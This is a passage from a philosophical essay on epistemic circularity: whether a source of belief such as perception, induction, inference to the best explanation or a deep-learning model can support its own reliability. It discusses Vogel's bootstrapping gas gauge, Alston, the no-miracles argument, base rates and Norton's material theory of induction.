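Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a good record on test data is not enough to justify scientists in believing that a deep-learning model is reliable. These models pass information through many layers of numerical weights adjusted in training, and models with equal test scores can behave very differently in use. In many fields, unusual events are also quite common taken together and very varied, so even a large test will miss many kinds of them.

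Duede then asks whether scientists could trust these models for the reasons they trust instruments. A mercury thermometer works through a physical process that connects its reading to the temperature. People relied on thermometers before they could explain this process, because experiments had shown under what conditions it was regular. A computer simulation works through mathematical procedures whose principles and range of application scientists know. Duede argues deep-learning models lack both kinds of support. A learned function determines the output, no physical law ties that function to its subject, and nobody can state the general principles it follows. He also rejects a comparison with human experts, whose reliability depends on having good reasons for their claims. He still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on these models, but on grounds of a new kind.

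The contrast with thermometers is less sharp than he suggests, since physical causes also connect a tree to a vision model, through a camera. The important difference is how much we can infer from a few tests about the cases between them. Mercury expands steadily as it warms, so a mercury thermometer that is right at 0 and 100 degrees is probably close to right at 74. A vision model may recognize a bus both upright and on its side, but mistake it for something else at an angle in between.

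## Using a source of belief to confirm its own reliability

The cook could test her thermometer because she already knew the temperature of melting ice. For the most general sources of belief, we may have no independent answer to compare with. Someone who wonders whether eyesight is accurate can look again, ask other people what they see, or read an instrument, but each of these relies on somebody's senses. Memory and reasoning raise the same difficulty. Philosophers therefore ask what self-validation, the use of a method to support its own reliability, is worth.

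### Circular premises and circular rules

An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises. "Induction is reliable, so induction is reliable" is a valid argument, but it gives nobody a reason to accept the conclusion. In 1953 Richard Braithwaite distinguished this fault from rule-circularity, in which an argument uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes how philosophers have used rule-circular arguments to defend induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

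Max Black's 1958 version uses a rule that starts from the premise that most As examined, in a wide variety of conditions, have been B, and concludes that the next A will probably be B. Suppose people have applied this rule to true premises 1,000 times and reached a true conclusion 900 times. Black applies the rule to this record, with uses of the rule as the As and success as B, and concludes that its next use will probably succeed. The premises report only past results, not reliability, but anyone who doubts the rule will also doubt the step from those results to the next case. Braithwaite and James Van Cleve defended induction in this way, and other philosophers have given similar defences of inference to the best explanation.

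Wesley Salmon objected that an absurd rule can support itself just as well. Under a counter-inductive rule, if most observed As have been B, we conclude that the next A will probably not be B. Suppose people have used this rule 1,000 times and it has failed 900 times. The rule then implies that its next use will probably succeed. If Black's argument justifies trust in induction, this one seems to justify trust in counter-induction.

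Van Cleve's answer is externalist, meaning that justification can depend on facts the believer may not know. For a reliabilist, Black's conclusion is justified if induction is reliable, whether or not anyone has checked. Counter-induction is presumably unreliable, so someone who infers its future success from its past failures is not justified, even though the argument has the same form as Black's.

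This answer does not help anyone still trying to find out which rule is good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an inferential practice may be trusted until it is shown to be unreliable, and that counter-induction's record shows it to be unreliable. But a counter-inductivist finds a bad record encouraging, and only people who already reason inductively will take past failures as a reason for doubt.

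A record of failure affects induction and counter-induction differently. If induction had failed 900 times out of 1,000, Black would have had to conclude, by induction, that it would probably fail next time. Counter-induction supports itself only as long as it keeps failing. Self-validation is also more suspicious when the method supplies its own record, and Black's record does not come from his rule. People find out whether a predicted sunrise happened by watching for it, and they need the rule only to get from the record to the next case.

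### Roxanne's gas gauge

In Weatherson's example, someone checked a device by trusting it. Jonathan Vogel described a longer procedure of this kind in 2000, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets out in detail. Roxanne's car has a very reliable gas gauge. She has never checked it and knows nothing about its reliability, but she believes whatever it shows. One morning she looks at it and reasons as follows:

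1. The gauge reads "full". She sees this, and her eyesight is reliable.
2. The tank is full. She learns this from the gauge, which is also reliable.
3. On this occasion the reading matches the contents of the tank. This follows from the first two steps.
4. After many such days, she notes that the reading has matched every time.
5. She concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable.

Every step uses a reliable process, so a reliabilist seems committed to saying that her conclusion is justified. Vogel calls her procedure bootstrapping. He thinks that it is plainly illegitimate and that reliabilism is therefore mistaken.

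The trouble does not come from induction. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Michael Titelbaum changes the story so that Roxanne knows from the start that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. After only one reading, she concludes that it matched the tank and deduces that the gauge is always right.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects many other theories too. He calls knowledge basic if someone gets it from a source without first knowing that the source is reliable. Any theory that allows basic knowledge, including some forms of evidentialism, seems to make it too easy to learn that a source is reliable. One of his examples works like Roxanne's, with colour vision in place of the gauge. The other, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, requires only a single look at a table:

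- The table looks red, and on that basis a woman knows that it is red.
- She knows that if it is red, it is not a white table under red light.
- She deduces that it is not a white table under red light.

The last step relies on closure, the principle that people can gain knowledge by deducing what follows from what they already know. But a white table under red light would have looked the same, so it is odd that one look could rule out that possibility. From there, it is easy to conclude that things generally have the colours they appear to have.

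One could block both arguments by denying that there is any basic knowledge, which would mean that nobody could learn anything from a source before learning that it was reliable. To learn that, a person would need to know that some of the source's outputs were true, perhaps by using a second source. But she would have to check the second source first, and since she has only a limited number of sources, she would eventually have to rely on one she was still trying to check. Ancient sceptics knew this difficulty as the problem of the criterion. Van Cleve concluded that theories without basic knowledge lead to scepticism, and he preferred to accept easy knowledge. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, objects that people who deny basic knowledge over-intellectualize epistemology. A three-year-old can surely know that there is a dog in the room without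 having thought about whether her eyes are reliable.

Ernest Sosa tried to keep both ideas by distinguishing animal knowledge, which requires only a true belief from a reliable source, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a coherent view of one's sources. But Roxanne could acquire animal knowledge that her gauge is reliable by bootstrapping, and then use it to build the coherent view that reflective knowledge requires. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, her reasoning would be the same as before.

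### What fifty agreements are worth

Suppose Roxanne repeats her procedure on 50 days and records 50 matches. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to make a forecast from such a record, doesn't fit this one because she could never have recorded a mismatch. The rule gives the next trial a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding after s successes in n trials, which here would be 51/52, or about 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that the rule treats trials as draws from an urn with an unknown proportion of white and black balls. For the rule to apply, it must be possible to draw a black ball, which here stands for a mismatch.

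To see what her record is worth, compare a gauge that works with one that is stuck at "half". If the gauge works, she records 50 matches. If it is stuck, she also records 50 matches, because she takes her belief about the tank from the gauge and then finds that the two agree:

P(50 matches | works) = P(50 matches | stuck) = 1

By Bayes' theorem, her new odds that the gauge works equal her old odds multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities. The ratio is 1, so if she began with even odds, she still has even odds after 50 matches, and would after a thousand more.

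Suppose she lowers a dipstick into the tank. Assume that the dipstick is always right and that the tank is equally likely to be at any of five levels, from empty to full. A working gauge will agree with the dipstick every time, and a stuck one only a fifth of the time. One match therefore multiplies the odds that the gauge works by five, raising the probability from 50% to 83%. After three independent matches, it is over 99%.

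The table shows how likely a gauge is to pass four checks, assuming that a long drive always lowers the fuel by at least one level. It includes a third possibility, a gauge that shows one of the five levels at random each time anyone looks.

| Check | Gauge works | Stuck at "half" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading matches a belief taken from that reading | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A second look a minute later gives the same reading | 100% | 100% | 20% |
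| Reading is lower after a long drive | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Reading matches the dipstick | 100% | 20% | 20% |

In the second and third checks, Roxanne gets all her information about the fuel from the gauge, apart from knowing that parked cars use none and moving cars use some. But a faulty gauge can fail these checks, so passing them is evidence that the gauge works. So using the gauge to test itself is not always a mistake. Her original procedure is worthless because she would have recorded a match whether or not the gauge worked.

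Sight can be tested in the same way. Smith sees a mug to the left of a loaf on a table. She predicts that the mug will be on the right from the opposite side, then walks round to check. If her eyes produced images at random, most such predictions would fail. In 1999 Goldman suggested that the relevant alternative to reliable vision is vision that errs at random. Such vision would give people many inconsistent beliefs, and they would stop trusting it.

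Systematic errors are harder to catch. If Smith's spectacles make every white mug look cream, a white mug will look cream from both sides of the table, and her prediction will succeed. Her test is evidence that her eyes do not produce images at random, but not that they show her the right colours.

### Investigations that cannot go against the method

Roxanne could have known before she started that her procedure would never count against the gauge. Titelbaum thinks that this is one thing wrong with it, though there may be others. He calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" if, before it begins:

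- the investigator is not justified in believing the claim;
- she knows that the investigation will not leave her justified in believing that the claim is false;
- she knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

According to Titelbaum, a correct theory of justification does not allow such investigations, except in a few special cases, such as when the investigator expects to lose some of her memory.

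Titelbaum illustrates this with a story about a king who hears an unreliable rumour that Giacomo, a visiting jester, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to entertain the court with stories of his conquests, which must be true if the rumour is true and convincingly invented if it is false. Giacomo is a ladies' man, and all his stories are true. A theory on which the king is justified in believing each story lets him infer that the rumour is true. But the king arranged to hear such stories whether or not it was true, and Titelbaum finds it absurd that anyone could gain justification by ordering favourable evidence.

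Roxanne's procedure fits the definition if she knows enough epistemology to foresee its result. Titelbaum imagines that her brother drives the car or adds fuel every day, so she can't expect any pattern in the readings, which removes the third check in the table. She knows in advance that she will find a match every time, and that on the reliabilist's theory she will be justified in trusting the gauge if it is reliable.

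Vogel had considered the suggestion that her procedure is faulty because it could only have had one result. He answered that this may not be a fault, since the process by which people come to believe they are conscious could not lead them to believe otherwise either. Titelbaum's first condition deals with this example because there is no earlier time at which a person knows something about her coming investigation but lacks justification for believing that she is conscious.

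Titelbaum deliberately defines these investigations by what the investigator knows beforehand. If he had instead asked whether the same investigation would have gone against the claim in other circumstances, he would have had to decide what counts as the same investigation. He recognizes this as the generality problem.

Reliabilists cannot easily adopt Titelbaum's requirement that a theory avoid no-lose investigations. He lists several ways to meet it. A theory can deny that anyone is ever justified, or reject closure. It can follow Crispin Wright, who held that people are entitled to trust basic sources such as perception without evidence. Or it can hold that people who lack justification can always know that they lack it. The last option would help Roxanne, because if her gauge were bad, she would lack justification and could know it. But reliabilists think that justification depends on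 facts she may be unable to detect, such as whether her gauge is accurate. Titelbaum suggests that anyone who wants to avoid both scepticism and no-lose investigations must give up either closure or externalism.

Jonathan Weisberg proposed a narrower remedy in 2010, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a possible ban on epistemic feedback. Feedback occurs when someone draws intermediate conclusions from her premises that make her final conclusion more probable than the premises did. Roxanne's premises are her gauge readings, which by themselves may leave the gauge's reliability at even odds. She infers the fuel levels from the readings, and the match between the two then seems to make the gauge's reliability almost certain. The ban would stop her from concluding that the gauge is reliable, but she could still learn from it how much fuel she has.

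### Alston on sense perception

Roxanne could have used a dipstick as an independent check, but Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers sources that may have no independent check. If you believe that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I can check by looking or by installing a camera, but then somebody must look at the photographs. Even if ecologists could calculate the goldfinch's location from a theory, they would have based the theory on observations. Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability takes premises from that source. He thinks it plausible, though not proven, that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic.

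Alston calls an argument epistemically circular when it relies on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. Anyone who accepts the premises already relies on the conclusion in practice, although it isn't one of the premises. He imagines someone who checks a large, carefully chosen sample of perceptual beliefs and finds that 97% are true. This could justify her in believing that perception is reliable, provided that perceptual beliefs can be justified before she has a justification for trusting perception. Her check also differs from Roxanne's procedure in that 3% of the beliefs failed it.

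Alston recognized limits to such arguments. They cannot rationally persuade anyone who truly distrusts perception, since that person will reject the premises. They also fail to satisfy someone who wants an argument for every premise, because she will soon have to use the reliability of perception as a premise, making her argument premise-circular.

Alston later made a more damaging admission, in a 1993 passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its record can show this in the same way that perception's can. Telling people this about perception offers them "a stone instead of bread", because they want to know which sources to trust. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) argues that Alston was right to be uneasy, and that his view has worse consequences than he realized.

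### Socially established practices

Alston therefore looked for a reason to trust perception that did not depend on its own results. He proposed assessing what he called doxastic practices. A doxastic practice is a group of habits for forming beliefs from certain kinds of input, together with background beliefs and ways of correcting mistakes. For example, people who rely on their senses learn that a straight stick looks bent in water. They acquire most of the practice from others, in a society that has kept it going for generations.

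These practices are much broader than the functions by which Alston sorted individual beliefs. In *Perceiving God* (1991), he grouped habits by the similarity of their inputs and outputs and by the background beliefs that people use to correct them. He allowed other groupings for other purposes, and did not claim that psychological facts fix the boundaries between practices. On his grouping, sight, hearing and touch belong to a single practice, while Christian and Buddhist contemplation belong to different ones because each tradition judges experiences by its own doctrines.

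Alston's argument for trusting established practices is practical. Nobody can investigate anything without using some practice. People could give up their current practices only with extreme difficulty, if at all, and any replacement would also lack non-circular support. So it is reasonable to keep using an established practice and to take it to be reliable, unless there is strong evidence against it, such as massive contradictions among its results. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a sceptic can agree that it is sensible to go on using our eyes and still deny that the beliefs they give us are justified. Lammenranta also argues, in *Circularity and Stability*, that Alston's attempt to evaluate sources without presupposing their reliability fails. Alston had abandoned the practical argument by 2005.

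Alston gave extra credit to practices that have what he called significant self-support. Any practice can support itself trivially if people use each of its results twice, as Roxanne did. Self-support is significant when a practice leads to findings that we would expect from a reliable practice and that a bad one could easily have failed to produce. By using their senses, people make successful predictions and control much of what happens around them. They have also learned how eyes and ears work, which helps explain why these organs are accurate. Alston knew that this support was still circular, since people have to look to see whether a prediction came true. But anatomists could have found that nothing in the eye responds to shape. Like Roxanne's second look at the gauge, such findings are evidence against the kinds of error that would have prevented them.

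### From sense perception to mystical perception

*Perceiving God* applies this account to Christians who believe they have perceived God, for instance as comforting them or giving them strength. Alston argues that these experiences have the structure of perception, because God's presence seems to be directly experienced rather than inferred. If he is right, seeing a maple and perceiving God are experiences of the same general type. The successes of eyesight would still be little evidence that mystical perception is reliable, because hallucinations can also seem to present an object directly.

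Alston's own argument does not infer the reliability of one practice from that of the other. It applies the same standard to both:

- Nobody can show without circularity that sense perception is reliable.
- It is still rational to rely on it, because it is socially established and nothing shows it to be unreliable.
- Christian mystical practice is also socially established. Its members have their own ways of rejecting an experience, for example because it conflicts with doctrine or makes a person proud.
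- Nothing shows this practice to be unreliable either.
- It is therefore rational for its members to rely on it, and the beliefs they form are justified unless they have stronger reasons against them.

Alston argues that critics apply a double standard when they demand independent proof from the mystic but not from people who trust their eyes. If he is right, both practices deserve an initial presumption of trust, but the evidence that supports sense perception does not also support mystical perception.

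The presumption is harder to extend to mystical perception than this suggests. One reason for continuing to trust the senses was that nobody can do without them, whereas many people live without mystical perception. Alston replies that a practice can be reliable even if few people engage in it. This is true of wine tasting, where only a few people can name the grape. But we can test them with the labels hidden, and it is hard to think of a comparable test for a mystic.

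If Smith says there is a maple in the garden, other people can look, and if they find only an oak, she was probably wrong. But if a woman says that God was present to her in a chapel, it does not count against her that the others there noticed nothing. Alston says we should expect this, since God may choose when and to whom he appears, and that critics are wrongly applying the standards of one practice to another. This may explain why such checks are unavailable, but it doesn't provide the evidence they would have given. If reports about the others in the chapel would be the same whether or not God was present, those reports are no better as evidence than Roxanne's matches.

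Alston thinks that Christian practice has some significant self-support. The tradition teaches that people who persist in it will grow in love and holiness, and some of them appear to do so. This prediction could have failed, so it is a real check, but it is a weak one because people who spend years trying to become more loving may succeed whether or not their experiences come from God.

Alston considers religious diversity the most difficult problem for his view. Suppose the members of five well-established practices describe ultimate reality in incompatible ways. At most one description can be right, so a person with no independent reason to prefer any of the five can't give each more than a 20% chance. Alston concedes that this diversity makes Christian beliefs less justified, but he denies that it removes their justification, since there is no neutral way to settle the dispute. He imagines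 several cultures that perceive their physical surroundings in incompatible ways, all with equal practical success, and thinks each would be reasonable to keep its own way of seeing. But each of those cultures would have a long record of successful prediction, which mystical practices lack.

The objection also depends on how one groups the practices. If all contemplative traditions form a single practice, its results contradict one another on a large scale, which by Alston's rule is evidence against it. If each tradition is a separate practice, its results may be fairly consistent, and the contradictions appear only between rival practices. Regrouping the traditions does not make any of their members' beliefs true.

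## Inference to the best explanation as a family of methods

Grouping matters just as much when philosophers judge scientific reasoning by its record. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found puzzling noise in their radio antenna. It turned out to be radiation from space, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. A hot Big Bang would have left such radiation behind, and no rival theory explained it nearly as well, so cosmologists accepted the Big Bang. *The Material Theory of Induction*, by the philosopher Norton, uses this case to introduce inference to the best explanation (IBE), concluding that a hypothesis is probably true because it explains the data better than its rivals. Scientists have reasoned this way about atoms, species and the ocean floor. Whether success with one of these subjects is evidence for the others depends on whether the inferences use the same method or are merely called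 by the same name.

### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realists believe that mature, predictively successful theories are approximately true, and that the unobservable things in them, such as electrons, exist or closely resemble things that do. Their best-known argument is that the predictive success of these theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly right. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, mention the example of quantum electrodynamics, which predicts the strength of an electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion.

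Richard Boyd and Stathis Psillos developed a version that concerns the methods of science as well as its theories. Newman (2009), in *The No-Miracles Argument, reliabilism, and a methodological version of the generality problem*, sets it out in five steps:

1. Science is remarkably successful in practice.
2. The best explanation of this success is that the methods of science, namely IBE, are reliable.
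3. These methods depend on background theories, which scientists accept because they have succeeded.
4. The best explanation of the methods' reliability is therefore that the background theories are approximately true.
5. So the best explanation of the success of science is that its successful theories are approximately true.

The third step matters because judging an explanation always requires some prior knowledge. An astronomer who infers from the colour of a galaxy's light that the galaxy is moving away relies on theories about light and atoms. If those theories were badly wrong, many of her inferences would be wrong too.

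The argument is rule-circular, since it uses IBE to conclude that IBE is reliable. Psillos defended it in 1999 much as Van Cleve had defended induction, arguing that the rule has to be reliable but doesn't have to be shown to be reliable.

This defence works only if "IBE" names a type definite enough to have a degree of reliability. The argument's evidence comes from scientists' inferences about gases, planets and living things, but the argument itself is an inference by philosophers about why science succeeds. The scientists' record supports it only if the two kinds of inference share whatever made the scientists' inferences work.

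### Newman's objection

Newman begins with the original generality problem. Reliabilists who follow Alston assume that psychological facts determine which type of process formed a belief. A realist would presumably defend this assumption by appealing to the best explanations in psychology, and so would use IBE again. Reliabilists can answer that the assumption only has to be true, and that they don't have to justify it. Newman replies that the same must then hold for IBE, so each use of it must belong to one relevant type. He calls the resulting difficulty the methodological generality problem and argues for it in three steps.

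He first shows that scientists have judged explanations to be best for many different reasons. He lists ten, and the table gives five of them with some of his examples.

| Reason for preferring an explanation | Example of success | Example of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| It describes a causal mechanism | Kinetic theory of gases | Ether theories of light |
| It unifies different phenomena | Darwin's theory of evolution | Phlogiston and caloric |
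| It predicts something new | Mendeleev's undiscovered elements | Fresnel's wave theory of light |
| It points to extensions of itself | Bohr's model of hydrogen | The same model, which does not fit other elements |
| It is simple | General relativity | No false theory, but simplicity is hard to define |

Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, which also seemed to explain breathing and the smelting of metals. Physicists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and they used this theory to improve their predictions of the speed of sound. They also thought that a medium called the ether carried light waves. All three theories explained a good deal, but scientists later rejected them.

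Newman argues that these kinds of inference differ in reliability, and that even a single kind is more reliable in some subjects and periods than in others. Looking for mechanisms worked well for gases but fits poorly with the chance events of particle physics. Unification favoured Newton's mechanics, which brought together Galileo's and Kepler's laws, but it also favoured the caloric theory.

Finally, Newman argues that one inference can belong to several types at once. People may have preferred Newton's mechanics for the causes it posits, its unifying power, coherence, simplicity or fruitfulness, or for some combination of these, which would be another type. Even a preference for its causes is ambiguous, since the causes could act by contact, at a distance or through a field. Newman sees no rule for choosing among these types that does not beg the question. He concludes that realists simply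 assume there is a unique type, which makes their argument premise-circular.

### Psillos's single genus

Newman also considers a reply, which he constructs from Psillos's 2002 and 2007 papers. Psillos thinks the variety is only apparent, because every use of IBE applies the same two-stage test. People first use their background knowledge to judge each explanation on its own and look for reasons to doubt it. They then rank the remaining explanations by completeness, importance, parsimony, unifying power and precision.

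One of Psillos's examples comes from Fresnel's work on polarized light. Fresnel's background assumptions left open whether light waves vibrate only across their direction of travel or also along it. He could explain his results without the vibration along it, so that explanation was simpler. In another subject, background knowledge might favour a mechanism or a law, but Psillos would still call this the same test. He therefore treats IBE as one genus, and he thinks it leads towards truth because a good explanation makes a person's beliefs more coherent.

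One of Newman's four objections is that scientists consciously look for reasons to doubt an explanation, whereas the defence of the no-miracles argument relied on facts that people need not be aware of. If Psillos answers that scientists use one form of IBE and philosophers another, he has admitted that there are two types. This objection seems weak, because a reliabilist can accept that a process consists of careful, conscious reasoning. She denies only that people must know the process is reliable.

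The other objections are more serious. Newman points out that the ranking also depends on background beliefs. Treating simplicity as a sign of truth makes sense only if the world tends to be simple, and a naturalist would have to learn that from science. He adds that the step from coherence to truth is also an inference. If it is an IBE, Psillos has used IBE to defend IBE. If it isn't, Psillos must give up his view that other kinds of inductive inference are forms of IBE.

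Newman also notes that the phlogiston, caloric and ether theories offered coherent explanations but were false. Psillos could reply that coherence leads only to approximate truth. Newman answers that coherence would then favour these discarded theories over those of Newton, Maxwell and Einstein, which broke sharply with what people already believed.

Even if all uses of IBE share Psillos's test, they may not be equally reliable. Suppose all the doctors in a hospital list the possible diagnoses, rule some out and rank the rest. They might be right about 95% of fractures and 55% of rare infections, because they know much more about fractures. Their success with fractures would then be poor evidence about their diagnoses of infections, although they follow the same two stages in both. Psillos gives background knowledge a large part in the test, so he should expect the reliability of IBE to vary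 with the quality of that knowledge. His genus is less crude than Feldman's "inferring", but it also groups together inferences that may differ in reliability.

### Whether Newman's evidence is good enough

Newman's own conclusion, that there is no unique relevant type, is too strong. Newman infers it from the lack of a rule for choosing the type, but there may be a fact about which type is relevant that nobody can yet state. Every token belongs to many types, as Smith's recognition of the maple did, and this alone does not show that none of them is relevant.

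Newman himself suggests classifying each inference by the feature for which people chose the theory, and this sometimes gives an answer. Suppose a physicist would have accepted Newton's mechanics without any account of causes, but not if it had failed to unify the motions of planets and falling bodies. Then she made an inference to the best unifying explanation, whatever other merits the theory had. The acceptance of Newton's mechanics seems to have no definite type partly because it consists of many token inferences, made by people who may have had different reasons.

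The charge of premise-circularity is also too strong. Someone can believe that each use of IBE has one relevant type and still deny that successful theories are approximately true, so the realist's assumption is not the same as her conclusion. But until realists specify the type, their claim that IBE is reliable has no definite content, and nobody can tell which inferences the success of science supports.

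Newman's historical cases are not enough to show that the kinds differ in reliability. Even if inferences to mechanisms and inferences to unifying explanations both succeeded 900 times in 1,000, a historian could still find a famous failure of each. Newman would need success rates to show a difference, but he has only a few well-known examples of each kind.

The same theories also appear under several headings. Newman counts the failure of the caloric theory against mechanism, unification and intelligibility as reasons for accepting a theory. If people accepted the caloric theory for all three reasons, its failure does not show which one misled them. Newman claims that one inference can belong to several kinds. The more often this happens, the harder it is to use his examples to compare the kinds.

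Some of the failures are also doubtful. Realists argue that Fresnel's theory was approximately true, which is all their argument requires. In separate work, Newman argues that phlogiston, caloric and the ether should not count in the pessimistic induction, the argument that today's successful theories are probably false because so many successful theories of the past were. If he excludes these theories there, he needs to explain why he includes them here.

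Defenders of the no-miracles argument also lack success rates, so these gaps do not support their argument. They infer that IBE is reliable in general from the successes of some of its uses, and this inference is weak if the kinds of IBE differ in reliability. Newman's examples give some reason to suspect that they do.

### The missing base rate

Magnus and Callender argue that nobody can obtain the figures that a general argument would need. They follow Colin Howson, who claimed in 2000 that the no-miracles argument neglects a base rate, the proportion of true theories in the group under discussion. They state the no-miracles argument in terms of probability. Suppose a theory has a 95% chance of success if it is true and a 5% chance if it is false, and that its overall chance of success is 90%. By Bayes' theorem, a successful theory is then 99.7% likely to be true. But these figures are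 consistent only if the theory was already about 94% likely to be true before anyone considered its success, so anyone who accepts them has already assumed most of the conclusion.

They compare this with a medical test that detects every case of a disease but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in 1,000 will test positive and only one of them will be ill. The next table applies the same error rates to theories, with success in place of a positive test.

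| True theories per 1,000 | Successful theories | Share of successful theories that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 51 | 2% |
| 100 | 145 | 69% |
| 500 | 525 | 95% |

Success is equally good evidence of truth in every row, because it always multiplies the odds of truth by 20. Whether a successful theory is probably true also depends on how many of the theories were true to begin with.

Nobody can find this number by counting. Scientists have considered far more theories than anyone could list, and Magnus and Callender point out that it isn't clear how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. Counting only the theories that mature sciences now accept would not help, because scientists chose those theories partly for their success, and nearly all of them would be successful whether or not they were true. If realists had an independent way to find out how many current theories are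 true, they would not need the no-miracles argument, and without one they must assume what their opponents deny.

The pessimistic induction has a similar fault. Magnus and Callender compare it to pouring half the balls from an urn into a second urn and drawing only from the second. The draws are a guide to the first urn only if both have the same mixture of colours. Similarly, in Newman's historical cases, even a complete record of how often past scientists went wrong in looking for mechanisms would be a guide to how often present scientists do only if past and present inferences were similar enough.

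Several philosophers have tried to answer the base-rate objection. According to *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019), realists defend only well-established theories, not current theories in general. Realists still need a reason to believe that most theories in this narrower reference class are true. If a theory counts as well established mainly because it has succeeded, the problem of selection returns.

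Dawid and Hartmann (2018), in *The no miracles argument without the base rate fallacy*, say that Howson's objection applies to only one of two versions of the no-miracles argument. They formally reconstruct the other version, which is closer to what Putnam and Boyd first proposed, and argue that it is valid. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, is less hopeful about purely probabilistic versions. He rejects a defence by Psillos and considers whether realists would do better to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation. But then they would again have to say which type of inference it is.

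### Arguing for one entity at a time

Magnus and Callender recommend giving up what they call wholesale arguments, which concern all or most of the things that mature sciences describe, and keeping retail arguments, which concern one kind of thing. When physicists came to believe in atoms in the early twentieth century, they relied on particular evidence, such as Jean Perrin's 1908 experiments and the theory of Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid). Nobody argued that most theories about atoms turn out to be true.

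Some retail arguments do need base rates, but scientists can find them. Physicists looking for the W particle observed events with the features their theory predicted. Other processes can occasionally produce events that look the same, and if they did so often, the observations would be weak evidence for the particle. Physicists used separately tested theories of other particles and collisions to estimate how often this happened. No one has a comparable way to estimate how often false theories succeed across science as a whole.

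A referee objected that retail arguments can be turned into wholesale ones. If certain features of the evidence made it reasonable to believe in atoms, it should be reasonable to believe in other things when the evidence for them has the same features. Magnus and Callender accept that this is possible in principle, but reply that the list of features may be too long and complicated to be useful. The referee has in effect raised the transfer question, and Magnus and Callender's reply explains why success in one case may be hard to extend to others. It also means that a retail argument for atoms is not evidence about genes or quarks unless somebody can show that the cases are alike in the relevant respects.

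### Local facts in place of general rules

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, gives up more than this. He denies that there are any universal rules of inductive inference, so in his view "IBE" does not name one either. He compares two inferences of the same form:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 degrees Celsius, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91 degrees Celsius, so all samples of wax do.

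The inference about bismuth is very secure and the one about wax is not. Norton's explanation is that samples of one element are generally alike in their physical properties, while "wax" names various mixtures. The fact about elements entitles a chemist to extend the result from a few samples to the rest. This fact need not hold without exception. Sulphur, for example, has forms with different melting points.

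Norton treats explanations in the same way. In the late 1920s Edwin Hubble observed that light from distant galaxies is redder than expected, and that the reddening is proportional to the galaxies' distance. Physicists could explain this by the galaxies' motion away from us or by the effect of gravity on time. They did not consider a reddening gas between the galaxies, because no substance known to chemistry would shift all the colours in the right way. Facts about the subject determined which explanations were available and which was best.

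In his later book, Norton searched famous examples of IBE for a feature of explanation that would account for their strength, but found none. He did find that the examples share a pattern in which scientists first show that rival theories conflict with the evidence or need extra assumptions that nothing supports. They then suppose that nobody has overlooked a better theory, which is much harder to justify.

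One of Darwin's examples fits Norton's pattern. Upland geese have webbed feet but rarely go near water. If they descend from water birds, the webbing is left over from those ancestors, but someone who believes that God created each species separately needs a further assumption to explain it. The pattern resembles Psillos's two-stage test, but Norton regards it as a loose similarity among the examples, too weak to support a general rule.

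Norton thus answers the question Newman put to realists. The success of inferences to mechanisms in the study of gases is evidence for inferences to mechanisms in another subject only if some fact connects the two subjects, as the uniformity of elements connects two lumps of bismuth, regardless of what the inferences have in common as explanations.

*For Universal Rules, Against Induction* (2022) argues against this view that Norton's local inferences are good only if they involve general principles, and that justifying these principles leads back to the usual problem of induction. For example, chemists presumably learned that elements are uniform by testing samples of some elements and generalizing to others, and that inference needed support too. Davey (2020) thinks there is a good case that facts license inductions, but finds Norton's arguments against universal rules inadequate, including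 the argument that IBE cannot be the rule behind all induction. If Davey is right, a general rule could exist and people would still need local facts to know how far to trust a particular use of it.

Norton's more recent work brings him closer to Magnus and Callender. In *Small-r realism* (2026), a draft chapter, he defends only the general claim that inductive inference from experience can give very strong, though fallible, support for theories. He leaves each science to judge whether it has obtained such support. He thinks the expansion of the universe has it, but no theory of quantum gravity does.

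Magnus and Callender's physicists need to know how often something else would produce the same evidence, which they can sometimes measure. Norton's chemists instead need to know what the cases have in common that produces the result. Without that knowledge, they may not be able to tell which results they can extend to other cases. Before Antoine Lavoisier and his successors worked out which substances were elements, chemists found it hard to judge which properties of one sample to expect in the next.

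## When testing one method supports trusting similar methods

Alston allowed that checking one process can support trusting "sufficiently similar" ones. On his theory, people need this inference constantly, because recognizing maples and recognizing oaks usually count as different processes. A test of Smith's skill at recognizing maples is therefore evidence about Smith's skill with oaks only if the two processes are similar enough.

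Alston advised testing a process on more cases when experience has taught us to expect more variation. Pollsters have to question many people, while chemists can determine an atomic weight from a few samples. He also advised choosing cases that differ in ways that might affect the result, so a test of arithmetic should include both easy and hard problems. The same advice applies to a family of methods, meaning methods that share a name, form or mechanism. The more we expect them to differ, the more of them we need to test.

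### Twenty correct readings

Suppose the cook now runs a cookery school and has bought a box of thermometers of one model. A unit's reliability is the proportion of its readings that are right to within a degree. She considers two hypotheses and gives each a probability of 0.5:

- Shared: all the units have the same reliability, because the factory builds them to one well-controlled design.
- Separate: each unit has its own reliability, because someone adjusts it by hand, and one unit's reliability is no guide to another's.

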